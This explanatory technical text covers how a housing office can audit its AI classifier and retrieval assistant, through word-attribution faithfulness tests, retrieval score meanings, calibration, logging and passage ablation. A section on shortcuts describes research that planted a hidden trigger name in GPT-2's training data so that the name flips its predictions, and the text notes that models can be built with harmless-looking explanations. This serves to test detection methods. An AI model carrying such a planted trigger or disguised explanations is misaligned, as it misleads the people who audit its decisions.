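Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted label's probability when an analyst removes the words that a method ranked highest. A large fall suggests that the classifier needed those words. Sufficiency is the fall in the same probability when the analyst keeps only those words. A small fall suggests that they were almost enough on their own. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) credits both measures to DeYoung and colleagues (2020).

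The housing office's linear classifier gave the tenant's web message a probability of 0.80, and "ill" and "heating" contributed most. Removing both leaves a logit of −0.7 and a probability of 0.33, so comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Keeping only those two gives a logit of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, so sufficiency is 0.18. Other pairs do worse on both measures:

| Top two words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
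|---|---|---|---|---|
| ill, heating | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ill, baby | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| heating, weeks | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The results depend on how many words count as top words. If a method selected all five listed words, its sufficiency would be 0, the best value in this example, but the office would learn nothing about which words mattered.

Neither measure checks the size of the scores. Shilpika and colleagues also use infidelity, which compares the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs, squares the difference and averages it over many altered texts. The classifier that gave "not bad" a score of 1 shows how this works:

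| Words removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by leave-one-out | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| "bad" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Over all three removals, the average squared error is 5.3 for leave-one-out and 2.7 for Shapley values. If the analyst removes only one word at a time, leave-one-out has no error and Shapley values have an error of 4. Which method has the lower error can therefore depend on the alterations tested. An office should test with the kinds of change that its reviewers will want to know about.

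### Texts unlike the training data

Deletion tests have a serious weakness when applied to a neural network. The network learns from whole letters, and a letter without its ten most important words may resemble nothing in the training data. The network may process such a fragment differently from the original, so a large fall in probability could come from the broken text rather than the loss of those particular words. The linear classifier avoids this problem because each word's weight stays the same whatever else is in the message.

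One simple check is to remove the same number of words at random. If that lowers the probability almost as much, the high comprehensiveness is weak evidence that the method ranked the words well.

Another way to make the altered text more natural is to replace a token instead of leaving a gap, as in a score developed by Shilpika and colleagues. The score uses every token that could stand in the same place. It averages the probability of the original response over these tokens, weighting each by its probability in that position under the language model. For "ill" in "my baby is ill", the likely alternatives might include "asleep" and "crying". The token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the real token to this average. The calculation covers the model's whole vocabulary, so it takes much more computing time than the common methods.

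Madsen and colleagues changed the model instead. They trained Steerling-8B to restore texts in which a mask replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all, so partly masked text is ordinary input for it. According to its developers, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This approach only helps an office that can choose a model trained this way.

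### Comparing methods fairly

A comparison can also be misleading if one method keeps more of the text than another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this flaw in a test meant to be less drastic than deletion. The test uses each word's score as the probability of keeping it, so a word with a score of 0.9 is kept in 90% of the altered texts and has its embedding replaced with zeros in the rest. The test then measures how much the language model's output changes. A version that resembles comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring words are usually zeroed out.

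The sufficiency version of the test keeps more words when a method's scores are generally high. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients. Random scores also got the better result, 0.132 against 0.089 (higher is better). Huang and Chan attribute such differences to the amount of text kept rather than to more faithful scores.

They solve this by raising all of a method's scores to one power, chosen for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 keep 65% of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81 and 0.16, which keeps about 49% and doesn't change which word scores higher. They repeated the test for 19 shares, from 5% to 95%, on five datasets and two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

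With the amount of text held equal, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both models. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the expected share of words was above half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order.

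No method consistently led on sufficiency. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, though, its lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where comprehensiveness reached 2.4, compared with at most 0.81 on the other four datasets. Averaged over those four, Grad-ELLM would have come fourth. Huang and Chan acknowledge that texts with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural input, so using equal amounts of text makes the comparison fairer but does not solve the problem of unfamiliar texts.

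Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with five other methods, including LIME and leave-one-out, on six language models and seven prompts. They measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, and ran a test that removes the top tokens step by step. In most cases, their score performed better than the others or close to them.

This is weak evidence for choosing a method. The researchers were testing their own score on prompts they had selected and modified. The six models had between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. Each model gave one response per prompt under each of two ways of generating text, and running the same seven prompts on more models does not make the prompts more varied. One of the competing methods could not run on the Llama model. A housing office could easily test several hundred of its own letters and would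 learn more about its own classifier that way.

### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a classifier whose behaviour they partly know in advance. They add a misleading clue to the training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check which methods give the clue a high score.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names as the clue. They took short extracts from film reviews and replaced some of the names, so that one "good" actor appeared in positive reviews and one "bad" actor in negative reviews. The planted names appeared in only 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews, then tested it on about 10,000 others in three versions each. The table shows its average accuracy over four training runs:

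| Type of review | Original actor | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When the planted name conflicted with the review, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points. With planted names in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier got every conflicting review wrong. Accuracy fell by 4 points even when a name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of those reviews had the matching label.

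Eshuijs and colleagues then compared three methods on 1,000 positive reviews. Each review appeared once with the "bad" actor's name and once with a random name, and a successful method would give clearly larger scores to the "bad" actor's name. LIME separated the two groups of names better than integrated gradients did. The researchers' own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), separated them about as well as LIME on one measure and left a wider gap between them on another, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. HTA traces label information through selected attention heads and needs one run of the model, whereas LIME needs 3,000 altered texts.

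They also switched off the attention heads that HTA had identified. A conflicting name then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, which is direct evidence that those heads produced much of the shortcut's effect.

HTA had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed the same kind of planted name. They warn that it may not work as well on other shortcuts. If a model gathers the meaning of a whole sentence at the final full stop, HTA could give the full stop a high score. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* planted artificial tokens and found that each method's success varied with the type of shortcut and the settings.

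The housing office could run a similar test on a copy of its classifier. It might add the name of an invented estate to some of the urgent training letters, then check that adding the name alone can make the copy label a routine letter urgent. If LIME then ranks the name first in most test letters, the office has evidence that LIME can find single-word clues in this classifier. The office would still not know whether LIME can find a clue that depends on a combination of words.

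### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used influence scores. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

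Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two lists have in common. Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position. Two exact scoring methods can rank words differently even for the linear classifier. When an analyst removes one word at a time, the top three are "ill", "heating" and "baby", in that order. Suppose 20% of web messages contain "ill", 40% contain "heating" and 10% contain "baby". Compared with the average message, the three words contribute 0.96, 0.54 and 0.72 respectively, so "baby" overtakes "heating". Feature agreement for the top three is 1, but rank agreement is one-third.

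The researchers found much larger disagreements in a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic. They applied six methods to 7,600 sentences and compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, compared with about 0.02 for two random orderings of a 44-word sentence. Some gradient methods overlapped more. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers had increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so random sampling is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Their network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, so the exact figures may not apply to current classifiers.

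In a further study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which one they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were about the method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. Of 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

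Agreement between methods does not prove that their scores are faithful to the model. Two gradient methods can agree because they share much of their calculation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training, so agreement may partly reflect a training target. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that developers can build a model whose explanations look harmless.

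If the office chooses between conflicting word scores only after a tenant complains, staff may pick the set that best supports the original decision. It would be better to test the scoring methods on the office's own classifier, choose one in advance, and record any later change.

### Why a score may not answer the reviewer's question

A tenant or reviewer often wants to know whether the decision would have been different without a particular word. A closely related question is how a model's output responds when one feature changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular scores cannot reliably be used to answer that question.

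Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the average output at the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own effect.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values further away.
- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including those made of straight segments joined together. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

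SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. Given these properties, someone who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when predicting how the model behaves near the current input.

Suppose two classifiers rate the urgency of a tenant's letter from a single input, the number of weeks without heating. The baseline is zero weeks, and the tenant has waited three. Classifier A's logit starts at 0 and rises by 1 each week. Classifier B's logit also starts at 0, rises to 4 after two weeks, and then falls by 1 each week. Both logits are 3 at three weeks, so any complete method gives the wait a score of 3. But a fourth week would raise A's logit to 4 and lower B's to 2, so the score cannot show whether a longer wait would make a classifier rate the letter as more or less urgent.

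Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible under their assumptions. For any behaviour near the current input and any score, there is a model that has both, because the model's behaviour further away can be adjusted to produce the required score. They express the result in terms of sensitivity, the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity, the chance of correctly finding that it is absent. Taking the worst case over all allowed models,

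specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem covers the worst case, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered a family of simple curves outside the theorem's assumptions, and the sign of the score was still wrong for at least a quarter of them. They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did so on images. None of the tests used text, so the size of the problem in a letter classifier remains uncertain.

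The theorem also does not directly cover a word that is simply present or absent, because such a feature has only two values. But Shapley values can leave the same ambiguity. Consider three classifiers that respond only to "heating" and "ill" and give a score of 0 when neither word is present:

| How the classifier works | Score with one word | Score with both | Shapley value of "ill" | Fall without "ill" |
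|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the words' effects | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs either word | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both words | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the office marks letters urgent at a score of 1.5 or more. Removing "ill" from a letter with both words reverses the decision in the classifiers that add the effects or need both words, but not in the classifier that needs only one of them. The Shapley value is 1 in every case, so the reviewer cannot use it to predict whether removing the word would reverse the decision.

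### Running the changed letter

The reviewer can test a word's influence directly by removing the word, running the same version of the classifier and applying the same threshold. This doesn't require a theory of how much each word contributes to the classifier's output.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can also answer broader questions. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a tenant's address affects the classifier's output. If at least a tenth of the possible replacement addresses would change the logit by more than a chosen amount, 22 random replacements have a 90% chance of including at least one such address, since 1 − 0.9²² = 0.90. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can vary together. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, with ten features and a small change to detect, about 20,000 runs gave a detection rate above 90%.

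A direct test still depends on what replaces the word. The reviewer can try several replacements and see whether they lead to the same decision. For the tenant's full letter, which the neural network marked urgent with a probability of 0.71, the results might be:

| Change to the letter | Logit | Probability | Result at a threshold of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "for three weeks" | 0.1 | 0.52 | Routine |
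| Mask "for three weeks" | −0.2 | 0.45 | Routine |
| Replace it with "since this morning" | −0.6 | 0.35 | Routine |
| Delete "freezing" | 0.5 | 0.62 | Urgent |
| Mask "freezing" | 0.3 | 0.57 | Routine |
| Replace it with "chilly" | 0.6 | 0.65 | Urgent |

All three changes to "for three weeks" make the letter routine, which is good evidence that the decision depended on the length of the wait. The result for "freezing" depends on the replacement, so the office should report all three outcomes. If removing a word has no effect, the reviewer should also try removing it together with words of similar meaning, in case any one of them is enough to produce the same decision.

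Shilpika and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities when a model runs repeatedly on graphics processors, even if the generated text is identical. The reviewer should therefore also run the unchanged letter several times to see how much its probability varies. If it varies by 0.01 from run to run, a changed letter with a probability of 0.595 is too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

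## What retrieval similarity scores measure

A log can record the exact scores that the assistant's search gave the office's passages. Interpreting them is harder, because one search can involve several components that score passages differently.

### Scores for shared words

BM25 is a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, explain the theory behind it. Many systems run BM25 alongside an embedding search because it is good at finding exact terms, such as form numbers and street names. The score is a sum over the words t in the query:

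BM25 = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg) ]

Here f(t) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and L_avg is the average passage length. The setting k₁, often 1.2, limits the effect of repetition. In a passage of average length, a second occurrence raises a word's contribution by 38%, and further repetition cannot raise it above 2.2 times that of a single occurrence. The setting b, often 0.75, controls how much a word's contribution is reduced in long passages.

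IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight. A common version is

IDF(t) = ln [ 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) ]

where N is the number of passages in the store and n is the number that contain the word.

Suppose the housing office adds BM25 to its search. It has 2,000 passages, of which 300 contain "repair", 50 contain "heating" and 5 contain "baby". The words' weights are 1.90, 3.68 and 5.90. A word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds exactly its weight, so the query "heating off three weeks, baby ill, repair time" might give these scores:

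| Passage | Shared words | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared areas 3.2: no prams or baby equipment on landings | baby | 5.90 |
| Repairs 4.5: routine heating repairs | heating, repair | 5.58 |
| Repairs 4.2: an engineer within 24 hours | heating | 3.68 |

The rule about prams ranks first because "baby" is rare in the office's policies. The emergency passage ranks last because its wording, "a child under five", doesn't include the word "baby".

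BM25 scores have no fixed maximum and tend to be higher for longer queries, so a score of 12 for one letter may reflect a worse match than a score of 6 for another. A passage's score also depends on the other passages in the store. If the office adds 50 new passages about babies, the weight of "baby" falls, which lowers the pram rule's score even though nobody has edited that rule.

### Scores from embeddings

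An embedding search compares the query's embedding, which is a list of numbers, with each passage's embedding. The dot product multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings, so only their directions matter. An embedding's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difference. For the query (3, 4), which has a length of 5:

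| Passage | Length | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 3) | 5 | 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 | 24 / (5×5) = 0.96 |
| C: (0, 10) | 10 | 3×0 + 4×10 = 40 | 40 / (5×10) = 0.80 |

Cosine similarity ranks A first because A's direction is closer to the query's, while the dot product ranks C first because C is twice as long. If a log records only "similarity", a reviewer cannot tell which ranking the scores support.

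If a model scales all its embeddings to length 1, the dot product and cosine similarity are identical. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) shows that straight-line distance then gives the same ranking. Some search software returns a distance instead of a similarity, where a lower number means a better match, so the log should also record which one the software returns.

### Scores from a reranker

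An embedding model processes each passage before anyone has written a query. A reranker processes the query and passage together, so its score can reflect whether "a child under five" matters to a tenant with a baby. This takes too long for every passage in a large store, so the reranker scores only the passages that the first search returned.

Many rerankers produce a raw score that can be any number. Software often converts this score to a value between 0 and 1 with the same formula that turned the letter's logit into a probability. Other rerankers are language models that assign probabilities to relevance grades, such as "related" and "highly relevant", and the software adds up the probabilities of the grades that count as relevant.

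Rerankers may also truncate long passages. In the tests for *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave each model only the first 256 tokens of a passage, which removed part of most documents in some collections. If the office's reranker has a similar limit, its score will not reflect an exception at the end of a long policy. The log should therefore record how much of the passage the reranker processed.

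### Combining two rankings

A system that runs both BM25 and an embedding search has two lists to merge. Adding the raw scores would make little sense, since a BM25 score of 5.90 would swamp any cosine similarity. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only a passage's position in each list:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher found in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* that the simple method of reciprocal rank fusion consistently beat each of the search systems it combined. *Retrieval-Enhanced Named Entity Recognition* (2024) reports that setting the method's constant to 60 gave the best average result in their tests, but that the best value depends on the application.

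| Passage | Ranks | Calculation | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1st and 4th | 1/61 + 1/64 | 0.03202 |
| Q | 2nd and 2nd | 1/62 + 1/62 | 0.03226 |

Q wins although neither search ranked it first. With a constant of 1 instead of 60, P would win by 0.70 to 0.67. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) also found the method sensitive to its settings, and reported better results from rescaling the scores to a common range and taking a weighted sum.

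Fusion discards the gaps between scores. A passage that ranked first by a wide margin gets the same credit as one that ranked first by 0.001, so a reviewer needs the original scores and ranks as well as the fused score. Rescaling can also hide information. If the software sets each query's best candidate to 1 and its worst to 0, some passage will score 1 even when the store contains nothing relevant.

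A value of 0.8 has a different meaning for each component:

| Score | Range | What 0.8 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 upwards, no fixed maximum | A very weak match, such as one shared word found in 45% of the office's passages |
| Cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | Depends on the embedding model |
| Dot product | Any number | Depends on the model and the lengths of the embeddings |
| Reranker, raw | Any number | 0.69 after conversion with the standard formula |
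| Reranker, converted | 0 to 1 | An estimated 80% chance of relevance, which may be far too high |
| Reciprocal rank fusion of two lists | Above 0, up to 0.0328 | Impossible |

### Whether cosine similarity measures similarity

Even within one model, a cosine similarity can be an arbitrary result of how the model was trained. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this for a type of recommender system in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* The system learns an embedding for each user and each item, such as a film, so that their dot products predict which items a user will choose.

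Passages A and C show how the problem arises. If we halve the first number in the query and double the first number in each passage, the query becomes (1.5, 4), A becomes (8, 3) and C stays (0, 10). The dot products are still 24 and 40, so training that uses only dot products does not favor either set of vectors. But A's cosine similarity falls from 0.96 to 0.66 and C's rises from 0.80 to 0.94, so C now ranks above A.

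Training usually includes a penalty that discourages large values. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. One applies to the product of the user and item embeddings. Rescaling the embeddings can change their cosine similarities without changing this product, so the similarities remain arbitrary. One permitted rescaling makes the similarity between every pair of different items zero. The other penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately, which rules out the rescaling and gives a single set of similarities. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this set is the best measure of likeness.

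Steck and colleagues illustrated the result with simulated data, in which 20,000 users chose among 1,000 items from five groups. Different permitted rescalings gave very different similarities between the items. The proof covers only linear models, while the embedding models used for text search are deep neural networks. They expect similar or greater problems in deep networks but did not test any.

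Bouhsine accepts the proof but attributes the problem to training rather than to cosine similarity. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, the system can no longer rescale individual numbers freely. Setting the embeddings to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. According to Bouhsine, many modern text models already apply this constraint during training. Steck and colleagues had also suggested training for cosine similarity, so the two papers mainly disagree about how widely the warning applies.

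Even when a cosine similarity is not arbitrary, it can match human judgement poorly. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine similarities from BERT, an early transformer model, understated how similar people considered common words to be.

### Calibrating the scores

Calibration converts raw scores to a scale with a known meaning. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) shows why cosine similarity needs it. The study compared six widely used embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with ratings rescaled to 0–1. A cosine similarity of about 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another.

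The models ranked the pairs about equally well, but their scores clustered in different ranges. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while the share with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across the models. E5, one of the models with very high scores, was trained contrastively, which Bouhsine lists among the approaches that keep embeddings at length 1. Such training may remove the arbitrary rescaling, but it does not make one model's scores comparable with another's.

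Tacheny used 5,749 other rated pairs to fit a curve for each model that converts its cosine similarities to the human scale. The curve always rises, so it never reverses the order of two pairs. Before this calibration, between 29.0% and 73.4% of the pairs scoring at least 0.8 had a human rating that high, depending on the model. After it, between 78.9% and 85.9% did.

On two other collections, in which people had rated how related sentences were, the calibrated scores were too low. For three of the six models, they were further from the human ratings than the raw scores had been. The calibrated scores were still comparable across models. Tacheny used pairs of sentences rather than queries and passages, and advises fitting the curve to judgements that match the intended use.

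Zhuang and colleagues tested whether relevance scores from seven rerankers matched human judgements. One was Jev, a commercial model whose vendor promises calibrated probabilities. Their main test used 2,786 query-passage pairs from 2021, which human assessors had graded for TREC, a series of search evaluations. Only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant according to the assessors. For MiniLM, a small reranker, the figure was 42%. Jev scored 1,006 pairs at exactly 0 or 1 and was wrong about 158 of them.

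Their correction needs just two numbers, a and b:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

Here p is the reranker's score, p′ is the corrected score, and logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. The values of a and b were chosen for each model using 2,257 pairs from 2019. On the 2021 pairs, which came from a different collection of passages, the correction reduced Jev's Brier score from 0.213 to 0.147. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a relevant passage, 0 otherwise), so lower is better.

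The same correction worked less well on four collections from other fields, where any grade above zero counted as relevant. Jev's average Brier score worsened from 0.197 to 0.214, although a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily improved. The housing office therefore could not safely use a correction fitted to web searches.

Suppose the office asks staff to judge several hundred pairs of letters and passages, and gets a = 0.8 and b = −1:

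| Passage | Reranker score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs 4.2 (engineer within 24 hours) | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Repairs 4.5 (routine heating repairs) | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Winter support 2.1 (heaters for tenants aged 65 or over) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Complaints 1.3 (late repairs) | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The order is the same, but if the office kept its threshold of 0.50, the heater passage would no longer go into the prompt, leaving only the emergency passage. Logging 0.30 without labeling it as a raw or corrected score would be misleading, so the log should contain both scores and the version of the correction.

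The question given to a reranker also affects its scores. When Zhuang and colleagues asked Jev a simple two-level question instead of the detailed one that TREC's assessors had answered, its Brier score rose from 0.213 to 0.322. After a separate correction for each question, the Brier scores were much closer, at 0.147 and 0.156. The log should therefore include the question's wording as well as the model version.

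Good calibration does not make a model better at distinguishing relevant passages from irrelevant ones. After correction, most of the seven models were similarly well calibrated, and the best results came from the models that more often ranked relevant passages above irrelevant ones. A corrected score of 0.74 means that staff would judge about 74% of passages with that score relevant, but they cannot tell from the score whether a particular passage is one of them.

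### What a high score leaves open

Relevance is narrower than readers of a log may assume. TREC's assessors had a separate grade for passages that seem related to a query but do not answer it, and Zhuang and colleagues counted those passages as irrelevant. A similarity score does not distinguish them from passages that answer the query. The heater passage scored 0.79 because it is about cold homes and help from the office, but the tenant doesn't qualify for the heaters.

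A search component compares texts without checking whether they are true. If someone typed "24 days" instead of "24 hours" in Repairs 4.2, the similarity score would barely change. Last year's version of the passage might be identical except that it promises an engineer within 48 hours. Both versions would score about 0.81, and the old one could rank higher. The office can prevent this only by removing old versions from the index or filtering by date.

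A high score also does not mean that a passage is sufficient. Repairs 4.2 applies when heating "fails completely", but that phrase might be defined in another passage that doesn't mention babies or repair times. That passage could score too low to be retrieved, and the prompt would then lack the information needed to decide whether the tenant is entitled to the visit, even though it included the highly relevant Repairs 4.2. A retrieval score also cannot show that the language model used the passage.

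### Passages that an embedding search misses

A relevant passage can also have a low score, possibly because each embedding is a list with a fixed number of values, called dimensions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that this number limits which combinations of documents a search can return together.

Suppose that a search must be able to return any set of k documents out of n, and that each wanted document must score at least 2γ higher than every unwanted one. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

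d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Each set needs its own query embedding, and the required gap in scores keeps those embeddings apart. Only a limited number fit into a space with d dimensions.

The office's 2,000 passages can form about 1.33 billion different sets of three. For a gap of 0.2, the formula requires at least 9 dimensions, and even small embedding models have hundreds. With a million documents, it requires at least 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and at least 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

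These figures are minimums. The formula gives 4 dimensions for returning every pair from 100 documents, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 when they adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the correct answers. They acknowledge that they cannot use the proof to predict which kinds of combination will fail, and that it does not cover searches that tolerate some mistakes.

The LIMIT dataset tests real models with 50,000 documents that briefly describe people's likes and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?" Each question has two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. BM25 was almost perfect because the questions and documents used the same words. In a version with only 46 documents, replacing those words with synonyms cut BM25's result by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one embedding model.

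The number of dimensions cannot fully explain these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-document version, but models with far more still failed on it. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the cause was how models embed the query. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known correct documents to search for the best possible embedding of each query.

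On nearly all of the 20 datasets, these ideal query embeddings found at least 95% of the correct documents on average. Embeddings that trained models produced from the query text rarely found more than 50%. Further training helped mainly with the queries it used. On a benchmark of complex questions, one large model found 98.2% of the correct documents for its training queries and 24.5% for new ones. The ideal embeddings show only that a good position exists, since the correct documents aren't known before a real search. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer investigating a missed passage should examine the query before blaming the size of the embeddings.

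*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that standard embedding models have predictable blind spots for particular entities, so the office could check whether a search for each estate or support scheme finds the right policy. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed cases that are impractically hard for models with one embedding per text but manageable for models with several. The models with several embeddings also did better on a benchmark based on those cases.

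### Logging what the search rejected

Suppose the office has another policy, Repairs 4.7, which offers a temporary room to a family with a baby if the heating is off for more than 48 hours. The assistant's draft doesn't mention it. A reviewer who has only the prompt would see three passages about heating and no sign that a better one existed. Several different failures could have produced the same prompt:

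| What the reviewer finds | Where the failure occurred |
|---|---|
| That day's index did not contain Repairs 4.7 | The office had not updated the index |
| A filter for "repairs" excluded the passage, which had the label "housing options" | The filter or the label |
| An exact search ranks the passage second, but the original search did not return it | Approximate search |
| The passage came fifth, and the search kept only four | The cut after the first search |
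| The passage reached the reranker, which gave it 0.41 | The reranker |

If the log includes candidates below the cut, the reviewer might find Repairs 4.7 in fifth place with a similarity score of 0.76. Complaints 1.3 came fourth with 0.77, but the reranker then gave it only 0.21. The reviewer can run the same reranker on Repairs 4.7. If that passage scores 0.88, the reranker would have scored the right passage highly but never received it. The office should then send more candidates to the reranker, since rewriting the assistant's instructions would not have helped.

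The query may also have contributed. The assistant added "repair time" to it, although the tenant had not asked about repair times, and those words could have favoured passages about routine repairs. With both the letter and the rewritten query in the log, the reviewer can search again without "repair time" and see whether Repairs 4.7 ranks higher.

This comparison requires the same embedding model and the same index. A new model has its own scale and may rank passages differently. A query embedding from one model also generally cannot be compared with passage embeddings from another. The log should therefore record the model, similarity measure and index version, and the office should keep that version of the index or a way to rebuild it. The log should also include the filter values used in the case, because a passage that a filter removed has no score.

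The log should have a separate entry recording whether the search was approximate and which settings it used. To save time, software for large stores often compares the query with only some of the embeddings, chosen so that the nearest ones are likely to be among them. This shortcut can miss a close match, and the missed passage will not appear among the rejected candidates. A reviewer who sees that the search was approximate will know to run an exact search on the same index.

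Rounding can also affect which passages are left out. Jev returns scores with two decimal places, so many documents tie. Zhuang and colleagues found that one apparent loss in ranking quality became a gain when they broke ties at random instead of keeping the BM25 order. A log should keep scores as the component returned them, along with the tie-breaking rule.

An office can store the identifiers, ranks and scores of 100 candidates in a few kilobytes per letter, but this record will still miss some failures. Wikum and colleagues found that longer lists contained more of the correct documents, but at 100 results the trained models still fell short of the best result possible with the index. To find passages that rank below the top 100, the office could keep a set of test letters for which staff have identified the right policies, and run it whenever the embedding model, the filters or the index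 changes.

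## Which passages shaped a generated answer

The search log records how three passages reached the assistant's prompt, but not which of them led the model to promise an engineer within 24 hours and two electric heaters. The office can investigate this by ablation, as it did with the words in the classifier. It removes passages from the prompt and measures how much less likely the model is to write the same draft without them.

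### Removing passages and keeping the answer

Before a language model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It can do the same for existing text. The software feeds in the prompt and the finished sentence, reads the probability of each token in the sentence given everything before it, and multiplies these to get the sentence's probability. The office can therefore keep the draft's wording fixed and change only the passages.

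Suppose this gives the following results for "We will also lend you two electric heaters":

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.60 |
| Without Repairs 4.5 | 0.61 |
| Without Repairs 4.2 | 0.58 |
| Without Winter support 2.1 | 0.02 |

The promise depended on Winter support 2.1, although that passage doesn't support the promise. Researchers usually report the change as a difference in logarithms, here ln 0.60 − ln 0.02 = 3.4. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is more informative than the plain difference because long sentences have tiny probabilities. A log-probability drop of 0.69 means that removing the passage halved the probability.

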